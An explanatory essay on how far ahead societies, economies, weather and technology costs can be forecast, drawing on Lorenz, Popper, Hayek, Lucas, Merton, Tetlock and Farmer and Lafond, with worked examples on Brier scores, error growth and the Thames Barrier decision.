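# How far ahead complex societies can be predicted, and whether such predictions can guide action

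## What is being forecast, how forecasts are scored, and why errors grow

Long-range forecasting is the attempt to predict what a city, an economy, a political system or a technology will be like years or decades from now. Some researchers think forecasts of whole societies fail that far ahead, others think parts of the future are predictable enough to act on, and others think a good plan should not depend on a forecast at all. This disagreement matters in practice because some decisions have to be made decades before anyone can see whether they were right.

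The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, intends to choose London's next flood barrier by 2040 because design and construction take many years. Its guidance, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, gives 2070 as the date when the present barrier will stop providing the required protection against storm tides. The guidance lists seven options for what comes next, spread over three possible sites: the existing one at Woolwich, and Long Reach and Gravesend Reach further downstream. Whichever option it picks, the Agency expects to need a second set of gates, with locks for shipping, by 2120. The choice therefore depends on forecasts of water levels 30 to 80 years later. The time between making a forecast and the date it is about is called the forecast horizon.

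### State forecasts and effect forecasts

The choice involves two kinds of forecast. A state forecast is a claim about what the world will be like at some date. For example, the water in the estuary could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 under the higher scenario of the UK's 2018 climate projections, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). An effect forecast is a claim about the difference an action will make, such as how much flood damage a new barrier at Long Reach would prevent, and what it would do to shipping and water quality, compared with not building it.

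Forecasting the effect of an action requires more than knowing the future state. A planner who knew the sea level of 2100 to the centimetre could still be unsure whether a new barrier at Long Reach would be better than an upgrade at Woolwich, because that also depends on building costs, who lives behind the walls and how ships use the river. The Environment Agency's 2012 plan favoured these two options. By 2023, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains, a review had found the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together, and the Agency now keeps all of them open. Effect forecasts are also harder to check than state forecasts. A tide gauge will show whether a sea-level forecast for 2100 was right, but if a barrier is built at Long Reach, nobody will be able to observe the estuary without it.

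A state forecast can come from a trend or from a model of causes. Trend extrapolation continues the past course of a variable without modeling its causes. Sea level at the Thames has risen over the last century, and the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* notes that the rise has accelerated over the last few decades. A straight line fitted to the whole century therefore gives a lower level in 2100 than one fitted to the recent decades. A causal model derives the future level from stated mechanisms, here the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of ice. An extrapolated trend can't represent an action, so an effect forecast needs at least some causal model, whether or not that model is correct.

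Climate science has its own version of the distinction between states and effects. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and pioneer of chaos theory, separated two questions: how the climate will change over time, and how it would differ if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) called the answers predictions of the first and second kind. He pointed out that an answer to the second question is not a forecast of the next century unless someone also predicts that the doubling will occur. He also noted that slowly changing features of the climate may make the coming decades predictable, but they also make those decades unrepresentative of the climate as a whole, so a simulation has to run longer to isolate the effect of the carbon dioxide.

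### How to score a forecast

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now bears his name. For a yes-or-no event, take the stated probability p, set the outcome o at 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap: (p − o)². The Brier score is the average of these squares over a set of forecasts, and lower is better. (Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2. The form given here is half of that and runs from 0 to 1.)

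A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so one miss at 90% adds as much penalty as 81 hits. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the event's true probability. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so both exaggeration and excessive caution worsen the score on average. The second term does not depend on the forecast and is largest when q is 1/2.

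Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 90% on many occasions, the event should follow on about nine in ten of them. A forecast can be well calibrated and still not be useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. To show skill, a forecast has to beat a baseline, which is a simple rule such as predicting "no change" or the past frequency. In *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, Wilson uses the Brier score for accuracy, reliability diagrams for calibration, and the Brier skill score for skill. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. Zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative value means the forecaster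 did worse.

The baseline matters most with rare events. Suppose that two coups occur in 100 country-years. A forecaster who always predicts "no change", giving coups a probability of zero, misses both and scores 0.02, which is much better than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%. A second forecaster gives a probability of 20% to ten of the country-years, including both with coups, and zero to the rest. She scores 0.016. The two scores differ by only 0.004, although she gave some warning of both coups and he gave none. Her skill score against the no-change baseline is 0.2, which makes the difference easier to see.

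Lorenz gave an example with a longer horizon. Anyone can forecast that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now, and they will almost certainly be right, but nobody would pay for that forecast.

### Three ways for errors to grow

Forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens, but they do so at very different rates, and what would improve them differs too.

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states end up far apart even though they follow the same laws. A small error doubles at a roughly steady rate. If it begins at one thousandth of the full range of the variable and doubles every two days, ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so after about 20 days it fills the range and the forecast is no better than a random guess. In general, the time until this happens is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(range ÷ initial error). Because of the logarithm, instruments ten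 times as accurate add only log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is 6.6 days. Extending the forecast from 20 days to 40 would require an initial measurement about a thousand times as accurate.

Forecast errors grow more slowly in a random walk. They come from independent shocks that arrive in every period, so even a perfect measurement of the starting point would not remove them. Because the shocks partly cancel, the typical error grows with the square root of time. If a quantity typically moves up or down by 2 points a year, a forecast of it is typically off by 10 points after 25 years and by 20 after a century. The best forecast for a pure random walk is "no change", which is one reason that baseline can be so hard to beat.

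Errors compound when a forecast uses the wrong growth rate. If an economist forecasts growth of 3% a year and the true rate is 2%, the error is barely noticeable after one year, but the forecast is about 28% too high after 25 years and more than 60% too high after 50. Reducing this error takes a better understanding of why economies grow at the rate they do, which is usually scarcer than data on their present size. Better data on present size would not reduce it.

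Forecasts of societies can suffer from all of these at once, and people may also change their behavior in response to the forecast, an effect that none of the formulas includes.

### The limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied case of error growth. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, explained why spending more on instruments probably cannot keep extending the useful range of forecasts. With a doubling time of three days, halving the observational error appears to add three days to that range. But the models behind that doubling time leave out the details of squall lines, thunderstorms and dust whirls, whose errors double in hours or minutes, and no regular observing network is likely to record them all. Uncertainty at those small scales spreads to the large ones. In 1975 Lorenz had estimated that after a day or so it produces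 errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. These errors then double every three days as if they had been there from the start, and he concluded that day-to-day weather prediction has an absolute limit of a few weeks. On his argument, successive halvings of the observational error add less and less time and the total is finite, whereas in the simple chaotic system above each halving adds the same number of days.

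The familiar two-week figure is less certain than the argument behind it. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others. It rested on an early simulation in which errors took five days to double, and later models gave shorter doubling times. For his 1982 paper, Lorenz used 100 days of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), comparing those issued at different ranges for the same day. He fitted the equation dE/dt = aE − bE², in which the error E doubles steadily while small and then levels off, and obtained a doubling time of 2.4 days. (On such a curve, the error in the 20-day example would be about half its maximum on day 20.) *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)* (Magnusson, 2026) applies the method to recent ECMWF forecasts and reports that quality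 has improved substantially since then, though considerable errors remain in conditions near the ground. Physics-based experiments that Vonich and Hakim review put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics.

Machine-learning weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. They learn from about 40 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and they now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. Vonich and Hakim tested one of them, GraphCast, on the weather of 2020. Because they knew how that weather had turned out, they could adjust the starting conditions of 732 forecasts, within roughly the usual margin of measurement error, until the model's output matched events as closely as possible. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and every forecast improved. A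 subset of 61 forecasts with longer tuning stayed useful for 27.5 days, by the usual test of a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from the seasonal norm, and showed some detectable skill for 33 days.

These are hindcasts, and nobody has a method for finding such starting conditions before the weather happens. Part of the tuning also seems to have corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The results still suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought.

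Later work gives reason to doubt that inference. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that machine-learning models lack the explosive growth of tiny errors, and they trace the gap to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days. The hourly version, run continuously, stays skilful for 2.0 days, but its error growth is much closer to that of a physics-based model. The same team also built networks for a toy system with known equations. When a network learned from only the slow variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that each produce a range of forecasts. Errors spread to larger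 scales as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly, though the test covered only one start date, in June 2021.

A model that lacks the mechanism Lorenz blamed is poorly suited to testing whether that mechanism sets a limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious, noting that disagreement with a physics-based model does not by itself prove a machine-learning model wrong. The hindcasts are a good reason to treat the two-week figure as uncertain, but they have not yet led to longer forecasts issued in advance.

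### Averages, and risks that add up

For 2070, the Thames planners need to know the average sea level and how often storms will push the tide above a given height, not the weather on a particular night, which cannot be predicted more than a few weeks ahead. Climate is a set of such statistics. To study their predictability, Lorenz asked how slowly large errors approach their ceiling, rather than how fast small errors grow. The ocean's surface temperature changes slowly, so forecasters can often predict it for a while by assuming that it will persist, and can then predict the average weather that goes with it. ECMWF counts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, among the large, slow patterns that are more predictable than small, fast ones. According to *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), slow and predictable changes in the ocean, land and ice drive the trends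 in climate models over decades, even though the models are chaotic from day to day.

This predictability has its own limits. Lorenz thought that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He also warned that a formula fitted to present-day observations may fail under conditions that nobody has observed. A weather service can check its forecasts every day, but a climate modeller has to wait years or decades. Forecasting a society by its averages requires finding parts of it that change as slowly as the ocean does, and testing those forecasts takes just as long.

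Small annual probabilities can also become large over long horizons. If an event has probability p each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century. The result is sensitive to p, which is hard to measure for rare events. At 0.5% a year, the chance over the century is 39%, and at 2% it is 87%. The result also changes if p drifts, as it would beside a rising sea. If p is 1% for the first fifty years and 2% for the next fifty, the chance is 78%. At the 1% rate, a forecaster who says "no flood" every year can expect to be right in 99 years out of 100 and to earn an excellent Brier score, but a city that relies on that forecast when deciding where to build will more likely than not be flooded within the century.

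## The case that societies cannot be forecast decades ahead

Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood over a century because they have some idea of the yearly probability and how fast it is changing. Sceptics about long-range social forecasting doubt that anyone has equivalent figures for a whole society. People make new discoveries after a forecast is written, and they change their behavior in response to policies and to the forecasts themselves. Occasionally an event is much larger than any on record. These facts support several separate arguments, some of which rule out less than people often suppose.

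### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against historicism, his name for the view that social science should discover the laws of historical development and use them to foretell its future stages. Marxism was his main example. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. According to Popper's own account, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He offered the later argument, about the growth of knowledge, as a refutation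 "for strictly logical reasons".

Popper defended the second premise on logical grounds. Anyone who had predicted the content of quantum mechanics in 1900 would already have had the theory. Popper thought the same was true of any predictor, human or machine, because working out its own future results would mean having them already. This is convincing about the content of a discovery, but less so about whether a discovery will come and roughly when. An engineer can without contradiction forecast cheaper batteries from how fast prices have fallen, even without knowing which chemistry will make them cheaper, though the forecast may be wrong.

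The premises also support the conclusion less than they seem to. Knowledge can strongly influence history without affecting every part of it within a given period. Everyone who will be 60 in 2066 is already alive, so a forecast of their number worldwide needs little more than today's population figures and death rates. Only something on the scale of a new weapon or a new disease would make it badly wrong. Popper accepted this limit. He wrote that his argument allows predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, which economists try to make, and that it rules out forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. His argument is therefore a strong objection to forecasting the weapons of 2066, but a very weak one to forecasting the number of 60-year-olds.

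Popper also objected to treating trends as laws, because a trend continues only while the conditions behind it last. He warned that a trend that had lasted for centuries could change within a decade. Anyone who extrapolates a trend for forty years is also forecasting that those conditions will hold.

The Marxist writer George Novack defended foresight in *Understanding History*, arguing that the purpose of natural and social science alike is to foresee correctly and act effectively. That explains why people want forecasts, but Popper asked whether forecasts are possible. An article in Mises Wire mentions an objection on Marx's behalf, that he described tendencies and did not claim they were inevitable. This is a better answer to Popper, who allowed conditional forecasts. But if other forces can override a tendency at any time, knowing about it does little to help predict the world in forty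 years.

### Hayek on dispersed facts

Popper's friend Friedrich Hayek, an economist, was more concerned with facts about the present. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he argued that prices and wages depend on what each buyer and seller knows about their own circumstances, and that no observer can collect all of this knowledge. Even an economist with a correct theory would lack the numbers to put into it. Hayek thought computers could easily do the calculation if someone supplied the facts, but he saw no way to get them.

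Statistics can sometimes replace such facts. A life insurer, for example, does not need to know which of its customers will die this year. Hayek, following the scientist Warren Weaver, called cases like this "unorganized complexity". He argued that the outcome in a market also depends on how the individual parts are connected, so averages can't replace knowledge of each part. He compared it to a ball game between evenly matched players. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can know all that. A spectator who knows the rules can still say what kinds of moves to expect.

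Hayek called this second sort of forecast a pattern prediction. It describes the general features of what will happen but not the particulars. For example, an economist can predict that if a city caps rents far below the market level, more people will look for flats than can find them. She can't predict who will miss out, or what the rent on a particular street would have been without the cap. Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can be tested. He blamed unemployment on wages and prices that were out of line with demand, and said his theory would be false if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, did not lead to unemployment. But nobody could use the theory to work out the wages at which everyone would find work.

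Pattern predictions can therefore be effect forecasts, but they usually give only the direction of an effect. That may be enough to choose between a policy that helps and one that harms, but not between options that are close, as the options for the next Thames barrier now are.

In the lecture, Hayek made a pattern prediction of his own, that substantial unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. US unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, after the Federal Reserve had forced inflation down. This fits his prediction, but he had given neither a date nor a size, and the economists he was criticizing also expected lower inflation to raise unemployment. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on his method, adds that a model of a complex system may omit relevant factors, in which case even complete data would not give a full explanation. So when a pattern fails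 to appear, it can be hard to tell whether the theory is wrong or something outside it interfered.

Hayek's argument rules out more forecasts if society mostly resembles a market than if it mostly resembles a life insurer's list of customers. Deaths in a large population can usually be predicted from averages, but much less reliably during an epidemic, because deaths then depend on who meets whom.

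### Lucas on relations that shift with policy

Even if individual prices are unpredictable, broad averages might move together reliably. By the 1960s many economists thought they had found such a relation in the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The main forecasting models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these models could not support that conclusion, however well they forecast the next few quarters.

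A business owner who sees the price of her product rise can't tell at once whether customers want more of it, in which case she should expand, or all prices are rising, in which case she has no reason to. She judges partly by the inflation she was expecting. If inflation turns out higher than people expected, many owners mistake some of it for extra demand and produce more, but inflation that everyone expected has no such effect.

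Lucas worked with output, but the reasoning is easier to follow with unemployment. Suppose that normal unemployment is 5% and that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years, inflation varies between 1% and 3% while people expect 2%, so unemployment varies between 5.5% and 4.5%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment finds that this line fits perfectly:

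unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

According to the economist's line, inflation of 6% should bring unemployment down to 3%. If the government tries this, unemployment falls to 3% at first, while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation stays at 6%. If the government then cuts inflation to 2% before expectations adjust, unemployment rises to 7%. The line described the past accurately but was a bad guide to the new policy, because the policy changed what people expected.

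The strength of the effect can change too. In Lucas's model, it depends on how much of the variation in prices comes from shifts in demand between products and how much from general inflation. If the two contribute equally, owners attribute half of any surprise price rise to demand for their own product. If a more erratic policy triples the variance of general inflation, they attribute only a quarter to it, and each point of unexpected inflation affects output half as much as before.

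Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. If firms think the credit is permanent, they can take their time, but if they expect it to lapse, they will buy before it does. He calculated the effect of a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Switching it on would raise the amount of capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a standard method implied, because that method assumed firms believed the credit was permanent. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce the ratio somewhat.

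Sargent (1980) illustrated the same idea with American football in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and when it is near its own end of the field it nearly always kicks the ball away on the fourth. Someone who knew nothing about the game could predict this from past matches. If the league allowed six downs, the prediction would fail because the team would have no reason to kick on the fourth. Sargent added that standard models built in the late 1960s failed to predict the effects of the large deficits and rapid money creation of the 1970s. This is some evidence for Lucas, although the oil shocks of that decade would have caused errors in those models' forecasts even if nobody had changed their behavior.

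Lucas noticed that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, as they would have to if the true coefficients were drifting. If the coefficients follow a random walk, a model can be accurate a quarter ahead while the uncertainty in its long-run results has no limit. A good short-term record would then be no evidence that its thirty-year simulations were right.

Lucas allowed that economists may be able to forecast how people will respond to a new rule, based on how behavior varied under earlier rules, if the government announces the rule and sticks to it and people understand it. But few economic rules stay in place for decades, which limits how far ahead this can help. Other economists accept his argument but keep using the old equations because they assume the shifts are small. That may be reasonable for a minor policy change, but Lucas's tax-credit example is a reason to check whether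 the shifts really are small.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can react to forecasts as well as to policies. Reflexivity is the change in a system that results when people act on forecasts or models of it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton illustrated it with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumor spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

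He also described the reverse case, which he called a suicidal prophecy and others call a self-defeating prophecy. Suppose health officials put the chance of a measles outbreak at 90%, parents respond by vaccinating their children, and no outbreak occurs. The forecast gets a poor Brier score, 0.81, although it may have been correct when issued and did a lot of good. The rumor about the bank, by contrast, would score very well. When people act on forecasts, the scores no longer measure how well the forecaster understood the situation.

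It is hard to know how often predictions fulfil themselves. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) counts a case only if a different belief would have produced a different outcome and at least some of the people involved do not realize that their belief helped to cause it. To an observer, such a case looks much like an ordinary correct prediction. For example, some banks that fail after a run do so because they were already insolvent. Experiments can tell the two kinds of prediction apart. For instance, researchers can tell teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, have exceptional potential, then compare those pupils with the rest at the end of the year. Nobody can run such an experiment on a national economy, so economic historians check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks would have predicted its failure. If not, they treat a run as a plausible cause.

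Public forecasts can be accurate despite reflexivity. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can sometimes allow for it. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when a forecast puts her ahead, so that she loses a fifth of a point for each point above 50% in the forecast. If a newspaper predicts 60%, she gets 58%, but if it predicts 58.3%, she gets 58.3%. The newspaper can find the right figure only if it knows the size of the reaction. A pollster might estimate that from earlier elections, but someone forecasting an economy forty years ahead would have to know how people will respond to forecasts throughout those forty years. Reflexivity matters very little, however, for the many long-range forecasts that influence hardly anyone.

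### Extreme events missing from the record

*Decision Making and Planning Under Low Levels of Predictability* (Makridakis and Taleb, 2009) argues that people overrate both the accuracy of forecasts and their own ability to judge how inaccurate those forecasts are. The second mistake may be more dangerous. A planner who knows that a cost forecast could be off by half can set aside enough money to cover the error, but she won't do so if she wrongly believes it could be off by only a tenth.

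A planner who treats the worst event on record as the worst possible will often be wrong, sometimes by a wide margin, even if nothing about the system has changed. The tallest man in one large crowd will be about as tall as the tallest man in another, but the largest losses from wars and financial crashes vary far more from one century to the next. Suppose, as a simplification, that losses of at least a given size become half as frequent each time that size doubles, and that one century is independent of the next. The chance that the worst loss of the next century is at least r times the worst of the last is then 1/(1 + r). That gives about a 33% chance of a loss at least twice as large and about a 9% chance of one at least ten times as large.

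Seismologists face the same difficulty and still produce useful forecasts. They can't say when a large earthquake will come, but small ones are common enough to give a reasonable estimate of how often large ones occur, and engineers design buildings accordingly. This estimate rests on the assumption that the relation between size and frequency holds for earthquakes larger than any in the data. The assumption is harder to defend for wars and financial crashes, because the records are shorter and societies keep changing. The argument against long-range forecasting is much weaker for quantities that cannot change suddenly, such as the number of adults in a country at peace.

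### Long chains of steps

The simplest sceptical argument, which needs no theory of society, is that a forecast can be unlikely as a whole even when each of its steps seems likely. Suppose that a city plans a railway to a poor suburb and expects the suburb to be prosperous in forty years. That outcome depends on ten steps, such as securing funding, opening the line and attracting employers. If each step has an 80% chance given that the previous ones have happened, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

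The result depends heavily on the inputs. A probability of 90% at each of the ten steps gives a result of 35%, and 70% gives 3%. People can also easily misuse the method by multiplying the overall probability of each step instead of its probability given the earlier ones. If a strong national economy would make all ten steps go well, a suburb that has completed five of them is probably in a strong economy, so the remaining five are more likely than they looked at the start.

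A bigger problem is that the suburb could become prosperous in some other way, such as through a new university. Suppose other routes would bring prosperity in 40% of cases, whether or not the city builds the railway. With the railway, the total chance is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.40, or about 47%. As a state forecast of prosperity, 11% is much too low because it leaves out the other routes. As an effect forecast it is too high, because the suburb might have prospered anyway, and the railway raises the chance by only about seven points.

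### What would count against the sceptics

Evidence against these arguments would have to come from forecasts recorded in advance and scored against a baseline, with the failures counted too. A few famous successes would prove little, since some of the thousands of forecasts people make will come true by luck. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has scored many political forecasts, but most covered a few years or less.

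Popper's argument would be weakened if forecasters repeatedly gave accurate dates, decades ahead, for developments that depended on discoveries nobody had yet made. A correct population forecast would not count against him, because he never ruled out such forecasts. Hayek's argument would be weakened if a model using only public statistics could predict particular prices or the fate of particular industries over long periods. Lucas's would be weakened if a relationship estimated under one policy still held under a very different one after people had had time to adjust.

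Researchers could test how much reflexivity matters by comparing the accuracy of published forecasts with that of similar forecasts kept sealed. Similar accuracy would suggest that people's reactions to forecasts make little difference, at least for that kind of question. They could test Makridakis and Taleb's claim about uncertainty more directly, by checking whether forecasters' ranges stay well calibrated over a period long enough to include wars and financial crashes.

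Most of these tests concern state forecasts, and success in them would not show that anyone can predict the effects of an action. To test that ability, a government would have to do something like introduce a policy in towns chosen by lottery, while forecasters recorded how much they expected those towns to differ from the others decades later. If their estimates proved more accurate than a guess of "no difference", that would be strong evidence against the sceptics on the kind of forecast that decision-makers most need.

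## The case that some long-range forecasts are good enough to act on

A lottery like that would take decades to produce results, and governments have to decide on flood barriers, pensions and power stations in the meantime. Defenders of long-range forecasting argue that some subjects change slowly and for known reasons, that some trends are regular enough for forecasters to measure their own errors, and that a written model is better than the one in a decision-maker's head. Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false. Few defenders claim that anyone can foresee a whole society.

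An imprecise forecast can still be useful. If a county will need a new hospital once its elderly population grows by more than 20%, a forecast of growth between 40% and 90% is enough to show that the county will need one.

### Slow variables with known causes

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who scored political forecasts, named two positions in this dispute. Radical Skeptics expect long-range political forecasts to become worthless quickly, whatever the subject. Moderate Meliorists expect accuracy to decline at different rates in different subjects, and think experts can give useful probabilities where the decline is slow. Tetlock first compared the two positions on forecasts of one to five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues extended the comparison to 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

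Population ageing is an example of what the Meliorists mean. When a statistician in 2026 forecasts her country's population in 2066, the most reliable part is the number of people over 65, because everyone who will be that old is already alive. Migration adds some error.

The number of people aged 25 to 64 is less certain, because that group spans 40 birth years and 15 of them are still to come. If births in those 15 years turn out 30% lower than she assumed, the working-age population will be about 11% smaller than her forecast. The number of schoolchildren will be at least 30% smaller than her forecast, because none of them have been born yet and neither have some of their parents.

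Fertility is the input most likely to be wrong. In South Korea it fell from about 1.2 children per woman in 2015 to about 0.7 in 2023. A forecaster who assumed in 2015 that the rate would stay the same would have overestimated the 2023 rate by about 70%. The same projection can therefore be a poor basis for planning schools but a good one for planning care homes, because the people who will live in them have already been born.

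Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how quickly the risk rises with the slope and type of soil. They looked for political variables that behave in a similar way and chose national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, where change is uncommon over 25 years but not so rare that predicting "no change" is always right.

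The forecaster then has to estimate how the probability of an event rises as the period gets longer, as the chance of a flood does. People often do this badly. They tend to judge a government as dangerous or harmless and then barely adjust the probability for a longer period.

Experts' 25-year forecasts were more accurate for nuclear weapons than for borders. The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to what he calls causal regularity. A country needs certain technology to build a bomb, and its leaders have to think the bomb is worth the sanctions, so an expert knows what to look for, but borders change for many local reasons. The explanation is plausible, but Treisman proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new topics.

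Sceptics can reply that many of the questions were easy. In their response to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the forecasters' success. They also accept that the result depended on how events happened to turn out. The experts gave Iran, on average, a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years. It did not, but if it had, and its neighbors had followed, the experts' advantage over non-specialists would have quickly disappeared.

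Another commentator, Paul Poast, objected that governments need a different kind of forecast. A minister wants to know how much tightening sanctions would change the chance of Iran getting a nuclear bomb, and she can't learn that from a forecast that the chance is 30%. Moderate Meliorism has some support as a claim about forecasting what will happen, but these results provide little evidence about forecasting the effects of a policy.

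### Trends with error bands

A sceptic can always ask why a trend should continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, responded by measuring how far technologies had departed from their earlier trends. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They started from a more general form, in which the cost of a technology falls by roughly the same percentage each year.

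They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. (Logarithms are convenient here because they turn a constant percentage change into a constant step.) A forecaster averages the yearly changes over the past m years to estimate the drift, then continues at that rate for t years. Her error is

error = sum of the next t shocks + t × (true drift − estimated drift)

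Let s be the typical size of a yearly shock, so that its variance is s². If the shocks are independent, the variance of the sum of t shocks is s²t. The estimated drift is an average over m years, so its variance is s²/m. Multiplying an error by t multiplies its variance by t², so the second part contributes s²t²/m. Past shocks don't affect future ones, so the two variances add:

variance = s²(t + t²/m)

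The first term is the ordinary error of a random walk, and the second is the compounding error from a wrong growth rate. They are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as her data go back, and the second is larger at longer horizons. With ten years of data and a forty-year horizon, the second term accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. In 33 years of data (m = 33), the drift was −0.10 a year and s was 0.15. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead (t = 17), so t + t²/m is about 25.8 and the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is 0.15 × √25.8, or 0.76. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% range of about $0.03 to $0.67.

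That range is too narrow. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, in which they pretended to be at a past date and forecast costs that were already known. They made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, probably because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond added this carryover to the model and set its strength to match the observed errors.

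With the correction, the range for solar prices in 2030 widens to between $0.02 and $1.13, with about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much as in 2013. If a rival technology started at a third of the price of solar and never got cheaper, the corrected formula would give solar about a 72% chance of undercutting it by 2030. Those odds would be a good reason to invest in solar, but not to abandon the rival.

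The solar forecast can already be roughly checked at ten years. Its central figure for 2023 was $0.30 per watt, or about $0.33 in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost of $0.26 for that year. The forecast was close, although the two figures come from different datasets.

There are good reasons not to generalize from this success. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would qualify, so the hindcasts probably overstate how well the method would have worked. The records are also short, and few allow a test at 20 years. At the longer horizons, progress was somewhat slower than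 forecast.

An error range that reflects the real uncertainty can also be too wide to help with a decision. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Coal power then cost about 5 cents, so the 2030 range runs from less than a tenth of the cost of coal power to more than twice as much.

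Farmer and Lafond's model only extrapolates, so it can't forecast the effect of a subsidy. A related rule, Wright's law, looks more suitable. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total quantity ever produced doubles, so a subsidy that raises production should lower the cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested this rule with hindcasts too, but the tests treated future production as known, and a real forecaster would have to predict it.

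It is also hard to tell whether production causes the fall in cost. Production of most technologies in these datasets has grown exponentially while costs have fallen exponentially, so the law that ties costs to production and the law that ties them to time fit the past about equally well. The difference matters for subsidies, because extra production will not make costs fall faster if they fall simply with time. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War suggesting that higher demand did reduce prices, but even there the two laws had about the same predictive power.

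### Experts against trend lines

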